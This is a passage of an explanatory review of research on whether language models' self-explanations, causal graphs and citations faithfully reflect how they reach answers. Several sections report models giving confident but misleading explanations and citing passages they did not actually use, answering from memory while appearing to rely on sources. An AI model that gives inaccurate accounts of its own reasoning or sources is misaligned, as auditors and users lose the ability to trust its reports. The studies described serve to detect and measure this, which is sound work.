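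Explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of them are bad. In the example above, the explanations might have corrected 14 predictions in every 100 and made 5 correct ones wrong. Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five of the predicting models got the case wrong after reading it. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, and the rate was around 7% for the leading models. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

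Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations that a model from a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT, had written for the same decision. These worked nearly as well as the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. For the other four families, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. They take the gap as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that models from other families lack.

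They may be right, but the advantage is small. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong about 30% of the time, so a 4-point gap in the score means roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that an outsider could supply. Much of a self-explanation's usefulness therefore seems to come from giving a sensible account of how a model would decide such a case, rather than from reporting what happened inside the model.

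The two studies disagree on one point. Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the models' own explanations. Explanations from untrained models did not help. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest, convincingly, that the difference comes from the tasks. A decision about a patient with nine listed features probably follows something like a rule, which a model can state. Their own system searched long, messy conversations for surprising behaviour, so it picked out cases where the obvious explanation was more likely to fail. Self-explanations can therefore be useful for routine decisions but useless for strange ones, where an auditor most needs help.

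The graph-contract audit is harder to reconcile with the positive result, since admissions and loans are routine decisions with listed features. But the audit measures whether a prediction stays within the limits of a graph drawn for the whole task, while the positive result concerns whether an explanation of one case improves guesses about a similar case. A model's explanation that it rejected a loan because of high debts could help predict its decisions on most applications, even if the model broke its contract whenever the postcode changed.

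### A causal graph of the model's own inference

Researchers can try to infer a model's causal graph from its behaviour instead of asking the model for it. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, do this for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The last node of the graph is the model's diagnosis, and the other nodes are concepts the model identifies in the text.

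1. Collect the model's answers. The method replaces the correct diagnoses with the ones the model gives, because the graph is supposed to describe the model and not the disease.
2. Find the concepts. The model reads small batches of descriptions and proposes features that distinguish the diagnoses, such as headache or sensitivity to light. For each description, it then records which diagnoses each concept supports. A headache might count towards migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.
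3. Write counterfactual texts. The model edits one concept at a time and then edits the result, which produces a chain of texts. For example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light.
4. Infer the arrows. A causal discovery algorithm looks for patterns of dependence between the concepts and the diagnosis across all the texts.

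The method needs the chains because the original descriptions contain too few combinations of concepts. If nearly every patient with a headache also dislikes light, no algorithm can determine which of the two the model relies on. The method keeps an edited text only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. If an edit fails, the model gets feedback and up to five further attempts.

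There is no correct graph to compare the result with, so the researchers checked whether the concepts with arrows into the diagnosis could predict it. For three models, these concepts predicted the diagnosis 63% to 67% of the time, while other sets of concepts averaged 56% to 61% and guessing would score 33%. The advantage was similar for film reviews, where the concepts with arrows scored 80% to 84% and other sets scored 75% to 78%.

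The comparison favors the graph because every alternative set had to lack at least one of the graph's concepts, and some sets were very small. The graph also fails to predict about a third of the model's diagnoses, so either it leaves out much of what drives them or the simple prediction formula can't capture how the concepts combine.

A more serious problem is that the model being explained also proposes the concepts, labels the texts, writes the edits and decides whether they worked. If the model's diagnosis depends on how educated a patient sounds, but the model never proposes this as a concept, the graph will have no node for it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's own labels and suggest human checks or using several models. It would also help to edit a text by hand, for example by removing the mention of light sensitivity, and see whether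 the diagnosis changes as the graph's arrows imply.

### Swapping the graph

Grounding systems like Causal Cartographer give a model a causal graph and rely on the model to reason from it. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model does so.

Their questions come from the Corr2Cause benchmark. Each question lists which of several variables, named A, B, C and so on, are correlated and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a causal statement follows. Several causal graphs can fit the same pattern, so the answer is yes only if the statement holds in all of them. In the researchers' method, the model first writes a summary graph, with arrows where all the possible graphs agree on the direction and plain lines where they differ, and then answers from that summary.

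In the probe, Qwen3.5-27B received a correct graph and the statement for each of 192 questions, without the original description. Each question was then repeated with one of two changes. Replacing the graph with another valid graph that reversed the right answer flipped the model's answer in 173 cases (90%). Listing the original graph's contents in a different order flipped it in 2. The model was therefore responding to the graph's content, not its format.

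This is strong evidence, but the model had only the graph to work from. When the researchers also showed it the original description, the swapped graph flipped only 28% of the answers, about 54 of 192, compared with 3% for reordering. The description now contradicted the graph, and the model's answers often followed the description.

That was arguably sensible, since the swapped graph was wrong for that description. But it also means the graph doesn't fully explain how the model answers when it can see both the graph and the description. In ordinary runs, the model's answer agreed with its own valid graph 98.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it uses the graph. Those graphs implied the correct answer 98.4% of the time, so a model that ignored its graph and worked from the description could agree with it nearly as often.

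Causal Cartographer's reasoning agent is closer to the version without the description, because it gives the model only a variable's direct causes and hides the rest of the article. This should make the answer depend more on the graph, but the model may well remember what oil cost in April 2020. Sun and colleagues limit their conclusions to abstract puzzles, where the variables have names like A and B and the model has no memories about them. Researchers could run the same probe on CausalWorld by reversing or deleting an arrow and checking whether the answer changes.

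The same approach works for single steps of reasoning. *Interventional Grounding Audits* tested GPT-4o on 50 logic puzzles by replacing terms in the premises and checking which steps changed. In 28% of the puzzles the model solved correctly, at least one step stayed the same when premises it should have depended on were changed. Reading those solutions would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether the cited source mattered

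A citation also implies that the model got its answer from the cited source. But a model that says travel restrictions cut demand for jet fuel, and cites an article, may have learned the claim in training and then searched for a passage that agreed. Audits of citation support don't detect this because they check only whether the article contains the claim.

A reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true may not mind, since the article supports it either way. But a model that picks sources to fit its memory will tend to pass over an article that contradicts it. Its answers also won't change when somebody corrects the articles, and being able to update answers that way is one of the main reasons to use sources.

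Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the term post-rationalisation for attaching a citation to an answer that the model already had. They counted a citation as faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) builds on their definition.

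The most direct test is to remove a source and ask the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) takes a model's answer with all the sources present, then withholds one source at a time and samples several new answers. If the model first gave the answer a source suggests, and stops giving it once that source is gone, that source influenced the original answer.

Like the loan test, the removal test is unreliable when either of two reasons would be enough to produce the answer. If two articles both report that restrictions cut demand, removing either one doesn't change the answer, even if the model used both. The model's memory can have the same effect as a second article. The test therefore measures whether the answer depended on the source, and it can miss a source that contributed to the answer.

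*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model's citations poorly matched the documents that influenced its output. Given ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited only the two relevant documents. Removing one of these two had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. A change in the citations alone counted as an effect, so this doesn't show that all seven documents affected the answer.

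### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

Putting a false fact in the source is a clearer test of whether a model is using the source or answering from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gives the false value is using the passages, and one that repeats the original value is answering from memory.

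| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four largest models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the answers they produced from memory, about the same as for answers from the passages. Readers therefore can't use the presence of a citation to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

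The rates depend on how wrong the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it was moved by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model can reasonably reject an absurd date, but it shouldn't then cite the passage for the true one. Qwen2.5-14B handled this better in about a quarter of all cases, where it gave the date in the passage, added the one it remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong. All six models are small and old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. If larger models remember more, the problem could get worse, but they may also be more likely to point out the conflict.

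Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect answers from memory without repeating the question, but software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation must be right in normal use, where the passage and the answer match, leaving no mismatch to detect. In their test, though, the cited passage contained the wrong date, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mismatch. The software gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory slightly higher support scores than the others, which suggests that it was also bad at detecting wrong dates.

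The best signal came from comparing how likely the model considered the disputed word with and without the passages. This comparison averaged 0.79 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Even 0.79 isn't enough in practice. If 8% of answers came from memory, and a detector caught 70% of those but also flagged 25% of the rest, only about one in five flagged answers would be from memory. Abbas and colleagues add that the signal mostly reflects what a model already knew rather than what it used.

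### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed the sources in a different way. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still among the sources.

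The citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better, and the test would probably have detected a difference of 7 percentage points or more. Rewarding a model for correct answers apparently doesn't teach it to cite the source it used.

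Khan and Bhuyan also show why such a test needs a control. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases before they planted anything and in 79% to 90% afterwards, so the high rate afterwards isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations. The original test by Wallat and colleagues had no such control and used a much larger model, so its figure of 57% isn't directly comparable.

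A moved citation is weaker evidence than a repeated date. It shows that the model matches citations to wording, but the article on Ledger may still have contributed to the original answer. The plot summary also gave some support for the claim once it contained the four words.

None of these citation tests specifically examined causal claims, but the date test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could edit an article so that it attributes a fall in jet fuel demand to a pilots' strike instead of travel restrictions, and then ask a model why demand fell. If the model still gave the restrictions as the cause and cited the edited article, the explanation came from memory. The researcher would have to vary how plausible the new cause was, because a model may reject an unlikely cause as Qwen2.5-7B rejected unlikely dates.
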